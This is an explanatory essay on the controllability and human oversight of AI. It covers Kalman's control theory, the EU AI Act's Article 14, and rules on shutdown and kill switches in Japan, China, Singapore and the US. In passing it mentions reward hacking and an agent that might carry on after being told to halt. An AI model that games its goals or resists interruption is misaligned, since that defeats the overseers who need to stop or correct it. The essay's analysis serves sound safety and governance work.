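# Controllability and human oversight of AI systems: the principle, its countermeasures and the evidence that they work

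## What controllability means and how it differs from oversight

Controllability is the ability of authorised people to stop, override, redirect, limit or repair an artificial intelligence (AI) system in time to make a difference. AI systems sometimes fail in ways that their developers did not foresee, and someone then has to slow the system down, withdraw its access to accounts or networks, switch it off or undo what it has done. Each such action is a countermeasure, and a system is controllable to the degree that its countermeasures work. Official texts often ask for much the same thing but call it human oversight, which means assigning people to watch an AI system, judge what it does and step in to correct it. The two ideas overlap, but they differ because people can be assigned to oversee a system that they have no working way to stop.

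### The Japanese draft of 2017

The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) is an early official statement of the principle. It lists nine principles for people who research and develop AI, the third of which is "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems."

In the comment below that line, the Conference said developers should try to assess the risks before release through verification, which checks a system's formal consistency, and validation, which checks whether it does what people want. Its examples of risks were reward hacking, where a system formally achieves its assigned goal but defeats the intent behind it, and behaviour that departs from the developer's intent because the system keeps learning in use. It suggested experimenting in a laboratory or a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, before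 putting the system to practical use.

For the system in operation, the comment directs developers to consider whether "supervision" and countermeasures are effective. Its examples of supervision are monitoring and warnings, and its examples of countermeasures are system shutdown, cut-off from networks and repairs. The English text is a tentative translation of the Conference toward AI Network Society's *国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案* (2017), and the original differs slightly in meaning. The word translated as "countermeasures" is 対処 (*taisho*), which is closer to "dealing with", and the word translated as "effective" is 実効性 (*jikkōsei*), which means effectiveness in practice. A developer who has installed an off switch therefore still has to consider whether it works.

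People or "other trustworthy AI systems" may carry out either task. Allowing AI systems to do so is practical because some automated processes run too fast for people to follow. But the comment contains no test of trustworthiness, and if one AI system is to shut down another, somebody must be able to rely on the first and, if need be, stop it too.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set up the Conference in October 2016 as an expert advisory body. Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Academics held most of the seats, alongside executives from NTT Data, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google, so the group that issued the guidelines included some of the companies whose engineers they address. The Conference deliberately made the draft non-binding because it considered regulation inappropriate while AI technology was still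 developing. It also wanted to avoid hindering particular techniques or placing an excessive burden on developers. The legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, classifies the result as "state-induced self-regulation".

The guidelines apply only to AI systems that can connect to networks, and only from the stage of development at which they are connected. The Conference excluded work in closed spaces, such as laboratories and secure sandboxes, citing academic freedom and the size of the impact on society. That exclusion is sensible as long as the space really is closed, which depends on its security. The draft describes this security as "sufficiently ensured" but gives no way to measure what is sufficient.

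A more important qualification is that developers should attend to the effectiveness of monitoring and countermeasures "to the extent possible", given the characteristics of the technology they have chosen. Similar words appear under safety, security, privacy and ethics, so this is partly a drafting habit. Under controllability, however, the phrase implies that effective countermeasures may be impossible for some technologies, and that a developer could release a system built on one of them and still comply with the guidelines. Developers can choose the technology first and then provide whatever control it permits, whereas a stricter rule would have made that choice depend on whether people can stop the technology.

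The wording had been firmer in April 2016, when the G7 ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu. Japan handed out a one-page document there, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The third of its eight principles was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The July 2017 draft replaced "ensuring" with "pay attention to" and dropped "by humans" from the principle, and the comment on it allowed AI systems to act as supervisors. The Conference gave no reason in the draft for either change. The weaker verb fits its wish to avoid regulation. Dropping "by humans" is harder to explain, because it changes who is supposed to be in control.

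Accounts of what the G7 accepted differ a little. Tsuchiya's *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), a presentation for the Japanese ministry, reported that the participating countries agreed to a proposal by the minister, Sanae Takaichi, to lead international discussions aimed at non-binding guidelines. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology in Takamatsu* (2016), issued on the closing day, records only that Japan proposed a joint analysis of AI's social and economic influence, to lead to a discussion of development principles. On either account, the ministers agreed at most to talk, and nobody adopted the eight principles as they stood. The talks continued, and Ken Sakamura's *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit* traces a line from Takamatsu to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation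 of mostly wealthy states, and of the G20 in 2019.

### The older engineering meaning

Control engineers had by then been using the word "controllability" for more than half a century, in a sense exact enough to prove theorems about. That sense goes back to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. Kalman called the thing to be controlled, such as a car or a chemical reactor, the plant. Inputs are the quantities an operator can change, such as the position of a steering wheel, and outputs are those an operator can measure directly, such as speed. The state is the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict the plant's later behaviour.

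Kalman called a state controllable if some input, applied over a finite time, brings the system from that state to zero, the equilibrium at which it stays when left alone. If this holds for every state, the system is completely controllable. In the more familiar version, some input can move the system from any state to any other in finite time. Gilbert (1963) credits this version to Kalman as well, in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*. The two versions are equivalent for the linear systems that Kalman analysed.

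An example that Gilbert used shows how a plant can fail the test while looking obedient. Picture two identical rooms, each with a heater, where both heaters answer to one dial. Each room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outside, and each gains the same amount from the dial. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two temperatures above that of the outside air, and choose the unit of time so that the rate of loss is one. Subtracting one room's equation from the other's removes the dial altogether:

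d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂)

The temperature gap between the rooms shrinks over time without ever fully closing, and the dial has no effect on it. An operator can bring either room to any chosen temperature but cannot choose both. Kalman supplied a general test for such cases. With two variables, it compares the direction in which the input pushes the state with the direction that results when the plant's own dynamics act on that push. If the two lie along one line, as they do here, the operator cannot control part of the state.

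Suppose now that the only thermometer shows the sum of the two temperatures. The reading will follow the dial, and an engineer who looks at nothing else will conclude that the plant is under control. Kalman made this point with his own version of the example. Gilbert also warned that parts of a system that play no role in the relation between input and output can be unstable, and can grow until they damage the system. This applies to AI at least as a caution. If a system responds as expected in everything its operators measure, that is weak evidence that they could stop the part that matters.

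Kalman also considered inputs with an upper limit, which any real heater or brake has. If part of the plant tends to move away from equilibrium by itself, an operator with limited force can bring that part back only from within a bounded region around equilibrium. Kalman's basic definition allows any finite time, but limited force imposes a deadline, because the operator must act before that part leaves the region. A countermeasure that works in the first minutes of a growing failure may be useless later. This is why "in time to matter" belongs in the definition of controllability for AI systems, although the analogy is loose and nobody has the equations to calculate the deadline.

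The difficulty lies in the equations, because Kalman himself called his main assumptions very restrictive. He assumed that a fixed, finite list of numbers describes the state and that the plant responds linearly to its inputs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a study of how people can supervise AI systems, takes two broader conditions from the same theory. The designer must know the system and receive sufficient feedback from it.

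Modern AI makes both conditions harder to meet. The Conference in Japan defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs in use, so the system a developer tests may differ from the one running a year later. Even if the software stays the same, its surroundings change. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls to limit a system's failures becomes impossible when the context changes or nobody constrains what the system may do. Their example is a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who could take the wheel. The plan fails when the passengers are children, even though the car itself has not changed.

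Feedback is no easier to get. Engineers can let software regulate a car's fuel injection, which is much too fast for human supervision, because they can write down every relevant scenario and set limits in advance. They cannot do the same for a large language model that edits the code of a complex program. They can test the result, but Manheim and Homewood point out that even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will do, so watching the edits as they happen is of little use. Manheim and Homewood also mention research on "Safeguarded AI", which aims at reliable models of the world and provable claims about what a system will do in it. Until something like this exists for general-purpose systems, nobody can derive their controllability as Kalman could derive a plant's, and people have to test whether the countermeasures work.

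### Control and oversight

People who write rules for AI often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood think this is dangerous, because an organisation may then meet a requirement by naming an overseer who has no means of preventing anything. They looked for a distinction in the literature on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

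They distinguish control from oversight by timing and organisational level. Control is operational and acts before a system goes into use or while it runs, to prevent failures. Examples include programmed limits and procedures for locking a system out. Oversight either examines what has happened or works at the level of policy and governance. It includes reviews that find and correct wrong decisions, appeals to a human reviewer, liability for damage, and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

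Some oversight aims to prevent harm. A detector may flag an anomaly and alert a person, or a team may attack a system before release to find its weak points, which is called red-teaming. But these findings prevent harm only if someone then halts the system, narrows its permissions or changes its design, and each of those steps is control. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent harm only through control. Oversight without control can still be useful. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment a day late can sometimes reverse it, and a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Both benefits depend on someone detecting the failure, and correcting the harm also requires that it be reversible.

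The distinction between control and oversight depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn, as Manheim and Homewood show with the example of a factory. An automated line makes a product, and a person at the end inspects each item and passes or rejects it. If the system is the line alone, the inspector stands outside it and corrects its mistakes after they happen, which is oversight. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector is a component that prevents defective items from leaving it, which is control by a human in the loop. The machines and the person's work are the same in both cases, and management decides which description to record.

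Manheim and Homewood argue that the choice is more than wording, because it affects how people then run the system. For safety, it also matters where the harm would occur. Inspecting products before shipping can prevent harm to customers, but it doesn't protect a worker beside the line whom a faulty machine might injure. Similarly, a person who reviews a language model's draft letter before it goes out controls the letter, but a person who reads the log of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as files, browsers or accounts) may be reading about payments it has already made. Any claim that a system is under control needs to name the harm in question and the last point at which someone can prevent it.

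Other researchers define oversight much more broadly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Their immediate concern is rules such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

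Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, which they illustrate with medical examples. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Systemic oversight often uses data gathered over days or weeks, as when a designer notices that the system's performance is drifting across many cases and has it retrained. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. Gaube and colleagues count halting, modifying or overriding an output as part of oversight, which includes the radiologist's correction. Manheim and Homewood would call that correction control, with oversight at most triggering it.

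The two groups largely agree on substance. Gaube and colleagues also hold that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is necessary and have the causal influence to carry it out, and they warn against arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The narrower vocabulary still makes claims easier to check. Under the broad definition, "human oversight" covers both the person who watches and the mechanism that stops the machine, so a report that it is in place may be true of the person alone. With separate terms, an auditor has to ask about each. Some controls also involve no person while the system runs, such as a dose limit in a medical infusion pump, and it would be odd to call these human oversight. It therefore seems best to use "human oversight" for the work people do, including their interventions, and "control" for the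 means that make an intervention effective. Controllability is the property of the system that allows those means to work.

Three common phrases describe a person's position relative to the "loop", the repeated cycle in which an automated process takes in information, decides and acts. They are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, so inaction blocks it. In principle this is the tightest arrangement, but the approval can be a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person is there to tick a box and the design leaves no room for independent judgement, and they cite Koulu's warning of an "empty procedural shell".

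With a human *on the loop*, the process runs by itself unless the person watching it steps in. Manheim and Homewood give examples from ordinary engineering: automatic flight guidance that pilots may use only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather, infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges, and industrial robots in safety cages. Each relies on both strict programmed limits and continuous human monitoring, and the arrangement fails if the person misses an error.

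A human *over the loop* decides how much the system may do by itself and which cases must go up to someone else, without following individual actions. If the person does nothing, those rules still apply to everything the system does. This phrase is the least settled of the three. Manheim and Homewood write "human-above-the-loop" and give tiered escalation and adaptive autonomy as examples. They classify it as a form of oversight, but list the human in the loop under control. From in to on to over the loop, one person can cover more activity, and preventing a particular failure depends more on the system's built-in limits. A person described by any of these phrases may or may not be able to stop the system.

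### Controllability and alignment

Alignment is a system's tendency to act as its developers or users intend. Researchers pursue it mainly through training, for instance by rewarding a model for helpful and harmless behaviour. A well-aligned system may still need further controls, and a system that accepts every command is not necessarily aligned.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, call a present-day AI agent controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it remains useful when no such signal is present. The second condition excludes systems that are easy to stop only because they never do anything. Li and colleagues argue that alignment makes good behaviour more likely but does not guarantee that an order from someone with authority will take effect when it conflicts with the task. An agent with an excellent record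 might still weigh an instruction to halt against other considerations and carry on with a task it was right to begin. They therefore require control signals to outrank the task, bind the system while it runs and stay in force afterwards, and they require that people can inspect the record of what happened.

Conversely, a badly misaligned model can be controllable if it runs in a sealed test environment with a working off switch, but only for as long as both the seal and the switch hold. A fully controllable system will do harm if the people controlling it command it to, which is why the definition is limited to control by authorised people.

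Li and colleagues call alignment necessary but not sufficient for safety. Alignment matters even if people can stop a system at any moment, because they must notice a failure before they can stop it. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to identify errors as the condition on which all oversight depends. Overseers who miss some failures need a system that rarely fails and a working way to stop it when they do catch a failure.

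Controllability and alignment are also less independent than their definitions suggest. If a stop order reaches an agent as a message that the model must interpret and obey, then controllability depends on one part of alignment, corrigibility, which is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. A mechanism that acts from outside, such as cutting the power or revoking a password, does not need the model's cooperation, provided that the model cannot tamper with it. The countermeasures in the Japanese draft (shutdown, cut-off from networks and repairs) can all work from outside, and if the model cannot tamper with them, a developer can test them without first establishing how well aligned the system is.

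## What official principles and laws require

Since 2017, governments, international organisations and companies have issued many texts that call for human control over AI. The texts differ on who must be able to intervene, by what means, how quickly, and whether anyone has to show that the intervention works. They are good evidence of what governments and companies expect, but weak evidence that any particular system is controllable, because a requirement can exist for years without anyone complying with it or checking whether others do.

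### Voluntary principles

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held in California in January 2017, half a year before the Japanese draft. Their principle on human control is that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems. It does not mention taking a decision back. Another principle calls for strict control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves, but names none. The safety principle goes further than most later texts in one respect, because it calls for proof. Systems should be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", but the principle leaves developers to decide when proof is feasible.

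In June 2019 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles, including one that AI should be "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Under this principle, systems should keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and should gradually become open to audit, supervision and tracing. Because the principle calls for gradual improvement, a developer may still claim progress on controllability when nobody can yet stop its system. The committee did not specify who should be able to intervene or how.

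The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, came closer to naming countermeasures when ministers revised it in May 2024. They added that mechanisms should exist to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The second condition is broad, since a system can behave in undesired ways long before it hurts anyone. The background note describes these actions as happening "by human interaction", but the principle omits those words, so an automatic mechanism could satisfy it, as it could under the Japanese draft.

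The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* qualifies its clause on overriding AI systems only with "as appropriate" and "as needed", but limits the neighbouring clause on the integrity of information to what is "technically feasible". A developer would therefore find it harder to use the limits of the technology as an excuse for a system that nobody can override. The Japanese draft permits that excuse with the phrase "to the extent possible".

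The Recommendation is not binding, and countries have implemented it unevenly. Global Trade Alert, which monitors government policies that affect trade, compared the national rules implementing principle 1.4 and found that they vary by jurisdiction. Even jurisdictions that impose the same requirement differ in the details.

The US Department of Defense set a more concrete rule for its own systems in February 2020. Under its "governable" principle, the Department will design AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Its advisory board had proposed wording that expressly covered both human and automated deactivation, but the Department adopted a shorter version that specifies neither. A separate principle, "reliable", provides for testing the safety, security and effectiveness of AI capabilities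 throughout their life. Together, the two principles imply that someone should test the ability to deactivate systems, but they set no pass mark, and the Department judges its own compliance.

*AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from Japan's communications and economy ministries (MIC and METI), combines the country's 2017 draft with two other guidelines. Like the draft, it is expressly non-binding, for much the same reasons. The ministries warn companies only that they may lose business if society finds their efforts inadequate.

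Unlike the other voluntary texts, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, has many rules about how the model itself must behave. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft's Human Control Requirements oblige Microsoft's models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and to stay within their authorised scope. The code ranks above the policies of operators (businesses that build services on the model), which rank above users' instructions. Operators and users can customise a model but cannot switch off the Human Control Requirements.

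The draft also requires a model to fail a task if it could finish only by breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that any violation of the code counts as a failure. This matters because developers commonly train agents by rewarding completed tasks, and an agent that is rewarded whatever method it uses has a reason to push past obstacles. Li and colleagues' condition that control signals should outrank the task is similar.

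These rules cover corrigibility, but they do not provide a switch that works when a model breaks them. There is no evidence yet that they change models' behaviour. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reported that Microsoft had not used the draft in training and planned to build models on a revised version from 2027. In its consultation, the company asked where the language was "too loose to evaluate", a sensible question to settle before claiming that a model complies.

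### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than any of these texts by writing human oversight into binding law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control, and AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

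Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively". The paragraph makes no exception for technology that is hard to oversee, so on a plain reading, a provider may not sell a high-risk system that people cannot oversee.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Using oversight as a last line of defence makes sense, but it leaves overseers to catch the failures that engineers could not remove, and these may well be the hardest to notice.

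Under paragraph 3, the measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them into the system "when technically feasible", identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. A provider that finds a technical safeguard infeasible can therefore prescribe a procedure instead, such as review by a second member of staff. The deployer's employees, rather than the system, then do part of the work of preventing harm.

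Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, and to interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A provider might meet this modest requirement with a warning in the manual, and an overseer who has read the warning may still defer to the machine.

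The other abilities in paragraph 4 are countermeasures. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is the most demanding part of Article 14 because stopping a machine does not always end the danger. If a surgical robot loses power with an instrument inside a patient, for example, the surgeon still has to remove the instrument.

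None of these countermeasures has a time limit. A stop procedure that takes ten minutes may be fine for software that ranks job applications but useless for software that steers a vehicle, and the only wording that distinguishes the two cases is the general terms "effectively" and "appropriate". This general wording may also allow a provider to argue that a system needs no stop button if a person always reviews its output. The right to reverse an output also has practical limits, since a bank can withdraw a wrongful refusal of credit but cannot, nor can anyone else, undo a night that someone has already spent in a police cell.

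Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 specifies a number of overseers. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in twenty-five. Separate verification prevents one reviewer from copying the other, but if the same resemblance misleads both, or both trust the system too much, the rate could stay close to one in five.

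The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so this exemption may remove the check where people most need it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk (in the Act's sense), they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Article 14, by contrast, requires only that overseers be able to stop the system.

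Neither duty comes with staffing rules. Deployers may organise their own resources, and the Act does not limit how many cases one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each. It does require immediate action in one case. If police use biometric identification to search recorded material for a suspect and a court or other authority then refuses permission, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the linked personal data.

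Providers also have to document their oversight measures and assess whether the system conforms to the Act before they sell it. For most of the listed high-risk uses, they carry out that assessment themselves. But Article 14 gives no test for deciding whether oversight is effective, and the technical standards that should help fill this gap are late.

### When the European duties apply

Nobody yet has to comply with Articles 14 and 26. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and policing. For AI that is high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators justified the delay by citing slow progress on standards and on national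 arrangements for assessing compliance.

The rules will apply to systems already on the market when they take effect only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment system from 2026 indefinitely without Article 14 ever applying to it, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

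The same amending law changed how the duties apply to products. A new Article 2(13), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on several of the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. For machinery, the European Union will instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules themselves by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's, so industrial robots should still have some form of human oversight, but the engineers who design them will find the details in machinery law.

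### Rules for AI agents in China and Singapore

Article 14 fits best where a system produces an output, such as a score or a match, that a person can examine before acting on it. An AI agent acts by itself, and some of its actions may be irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) surveys how governments have begun to deal with this. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. It sets out research priorities and good practice and has no legal force.

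China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous operations. In ordinary engineering, a circuit breaker trips automatically when a condition is met, while a one-click control lets a person act with a single command. If the committee meant the terms in this sense, the framework covers failures that happen too fast for people to respond to, as well as failures that a person notices. Bengio and colleagues describe these measures as mandatory, but the framework is guidance and sets no penalties of its own.

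The Cyberspace Administration of China followed on 8 May 2026 with an *Implementation Opinion on Standardising the Application of AI Agents and Promoting Innovative Development*. Chinese authorities use such opinions, which rank below laws and regulations, to steer government departments and industry. The title gives equal weight to promoting agents and setting rules for them.

In its voluntary framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tells organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. It gives four kinds of trigger: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Irreversibility is a useful trigger because it places the human decision at the last point where it can still prevent harm. But someone has to recognise in advance which actions are irreversible, and this is harder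 for a message that leads someone else to act than for deleting a file.

In a case study on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, the IMDA recommended that critical safeguards such as kill switches run on a separate control plane, a part of the infrastructure that manages the agent and that the agent cannot tamper with. This may be the easiest requirement in these texts to check, because an inspector can see whether any of the agent's accounts or permissions give it access to the kill switch.

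Article 14 of the European text requires a stop procedure but does not specify where it runs, so a provider could in principle offer one that depends on the model's cooperation. The idea that human control should be architecturally independent of the agent comes from the Singaporean case study, where it is a recommendation. Bengio and colleagues therefore read too much into the European text when they conclude that it, together with the Chinese and Singaporean texts, establishes a baseline requiring such independence.

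Their own principle of interruptibility is stricter than any of the official texts. It requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. They make developers responsible for building the shutdown and override mechanisms, deployers for deciding when to use them, and whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs for reversing its effects. Article 14 gives overseers the power to reverse an output but doesn't specify who repairs the consequences in other people's systems. That gap matters more for an agent with access to several companies' services than for a program that produces a score.

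### Shutdown clauses in American state law

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability by law. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over 100 million dollars to train. Developers would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training such a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for customers who trained or ran such models on their machines.

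The bill was more precise than Article 14 in several ways. Developers had to write down the conditions under which they would order a full shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. An independent auditor was to check their compliance every year. The shutdown clause still had a large gap, because it did not cover copies of a model outside the developer's control. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own computers, and requiring the developer to shut the model down would not stop those copies.

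Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not single out the shutdown clause, so the veto is weak evidence that anyone had found a shutdown capability impossible or too expensive.

Senate Bill 53, which California adopted a year later, contains no such clause. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A developer must describe how it responds to incidents. It does not have to include a shutdown procedure in its framework, but if it does,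 it must follow that procedure.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down. Both states set deadlines for reporting a loss of control to the government, but no deadline for ending it. A government might still order a shutdown under emergency powers, but that would help only if the developer could carry it out.

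### How the texts compare

| Text | Who must be able to intervene | By what means | How fast | Whether anyone must show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | People in general | None named | Not stated | Safety should be verifiable where feasible |
| China's governance principles (2019) | Not stated | None named | Not stated | Systems should gradually become open to audit |
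| US Defense Department (2020) | Not stated | Disengaging or deactivating the system | Not stated | Testing, under a separate principle |
| OECD principle 1.4 (2024 wording) | Not stated | Override, repair, safe decommissioning | "As needed" | No |
| China's Framework 2.0 (2025) | Not stated | Circuit breakers, one-click control | No figure | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | People who approve actions at checkpoints | Approval; in a case study, kill switches beyond the agent's reach | Before a sensitive action | No pass mark |
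| Microsoft's draft code (2026) | People directing the model | Interruption, correction and shutdown, which the model must respect | No figure | Microsoft is still consulting on how to evaluate the code |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Overseers with competence, training and authority | Override, reversal, stop to a safe state | No limit for stopping in general | Oversight must be effective, but Article 14 contains no test |
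| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers and operators of computing clusters | Full shutdown | "Promptly" | Annual independent audit of developers |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No requirement | No requirement | Deadlines for reports only | Developers must follow their own published framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No requirement | No requirement | Deadlines for reports only | No test of shutdown |

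Over time the texts have become more specific about the means of human control, but much less so about its speed. None specifies how quickly a person must be able to stop a system, which is reasonable because a single figure could not suit both a hiring tool and a vehicle. Regulators could instead require each provider to state how long a stop takes and how long a failure takes to do serious harm, and then compare the two. Deployers especially need the first figure, because without it they cannot know whether the stop button they have bought is useful.

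### Oversight as a formality

Apart from speed, proof has the emptiest column in the table, and critics had noticed this problem before the EU's AI Act existed. In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) studied the EU's policy papers on AI in courts and public administration. One of them, the European Commission's February 2020 white paper, offered four versions of human oversight: a person approves a decision before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person monitors the system and can stop it, or designers restrict what the system can do. Koulu objected that the policy left open how the person and the system must interact for any of this to protect someone.

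Koulu's explanation of why legislators like human oversight is persuasive. Oversight resembles the way institutions already make decisions, so it requires little reform. It is easy to write into a technical specification, and easy to verify because digital records show that somebody pressed the button or ticked the box. The records cannot show whether that person thought about the case. She warned that oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation while failing to protect fundamental rights.

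An empty oversight procedure can itself do harm. Koulu draws on the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent. The organisation can point to the overseer before anything goes wrong and blame them afterwards. People outside the organisation may also relax too soon. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one expert's complaint that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once somebody is overseeing it.

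Koulu's article analyses policy and legal theory. It relies on earlier research for the claim that people supervise automation badly, and it does not measure how often oversight fails. It also predates Article 14, and the final Act partly meets her objection, because Article 26 requires overseers to have the competence, training, authority and support that an empty procedure would lack. Data protection law had already moved in this direction. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that companies cannot avoid this rule by fabricating human involvement, because the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

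It may be hard for an inspector to tell whether staff have real authority to override a system or only formal authority. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an example from Poland's public employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help between 2014 and 2019. Staff advisers could formally override its choice, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The way the system displayed its results made them hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

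Those advisers would have failed the Article 26 test on training and support, and an inspector could have found that out from staff records. Their lack of authority would have been harder to detect, because every document would have shown that they could override the algorithm. The inspector could have discovered that managers forbade it only through interviews or from a suspiciously low number of overrides. A low number is ambiguous, since staff may also rarely override a system because it is rarely wrong. To interpret it, the inspector would need an independent sample of cases with known errors.

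The Polish example comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In its paper, the EDPS accepts much of the critics' case and lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight, including that overseers have working means to override a system, know what to do, and can make up for the system's defects. It warns that relying on people to catch errors can lead an organisation to postpone proper testing, and says oversight should complement sound engineering and cannot compensate for the lack of it.

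The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) keeps the requirement for human oversight and, following work by Sterz and colleagues, specifies four conditions under which it can be effective. First, the system must give overseers the means to intervene. Second, overseers must have the information they need to judge its decisions. Third, they must have agency, including the ability to override the system. Fourth, they must intend to reduce risks to the people affected rather than, for instance, to meet a target for the number of cases processed. The EDPS adds organisational measures such as decent working conditions, enough time for each review and freedom from punishment for an override.

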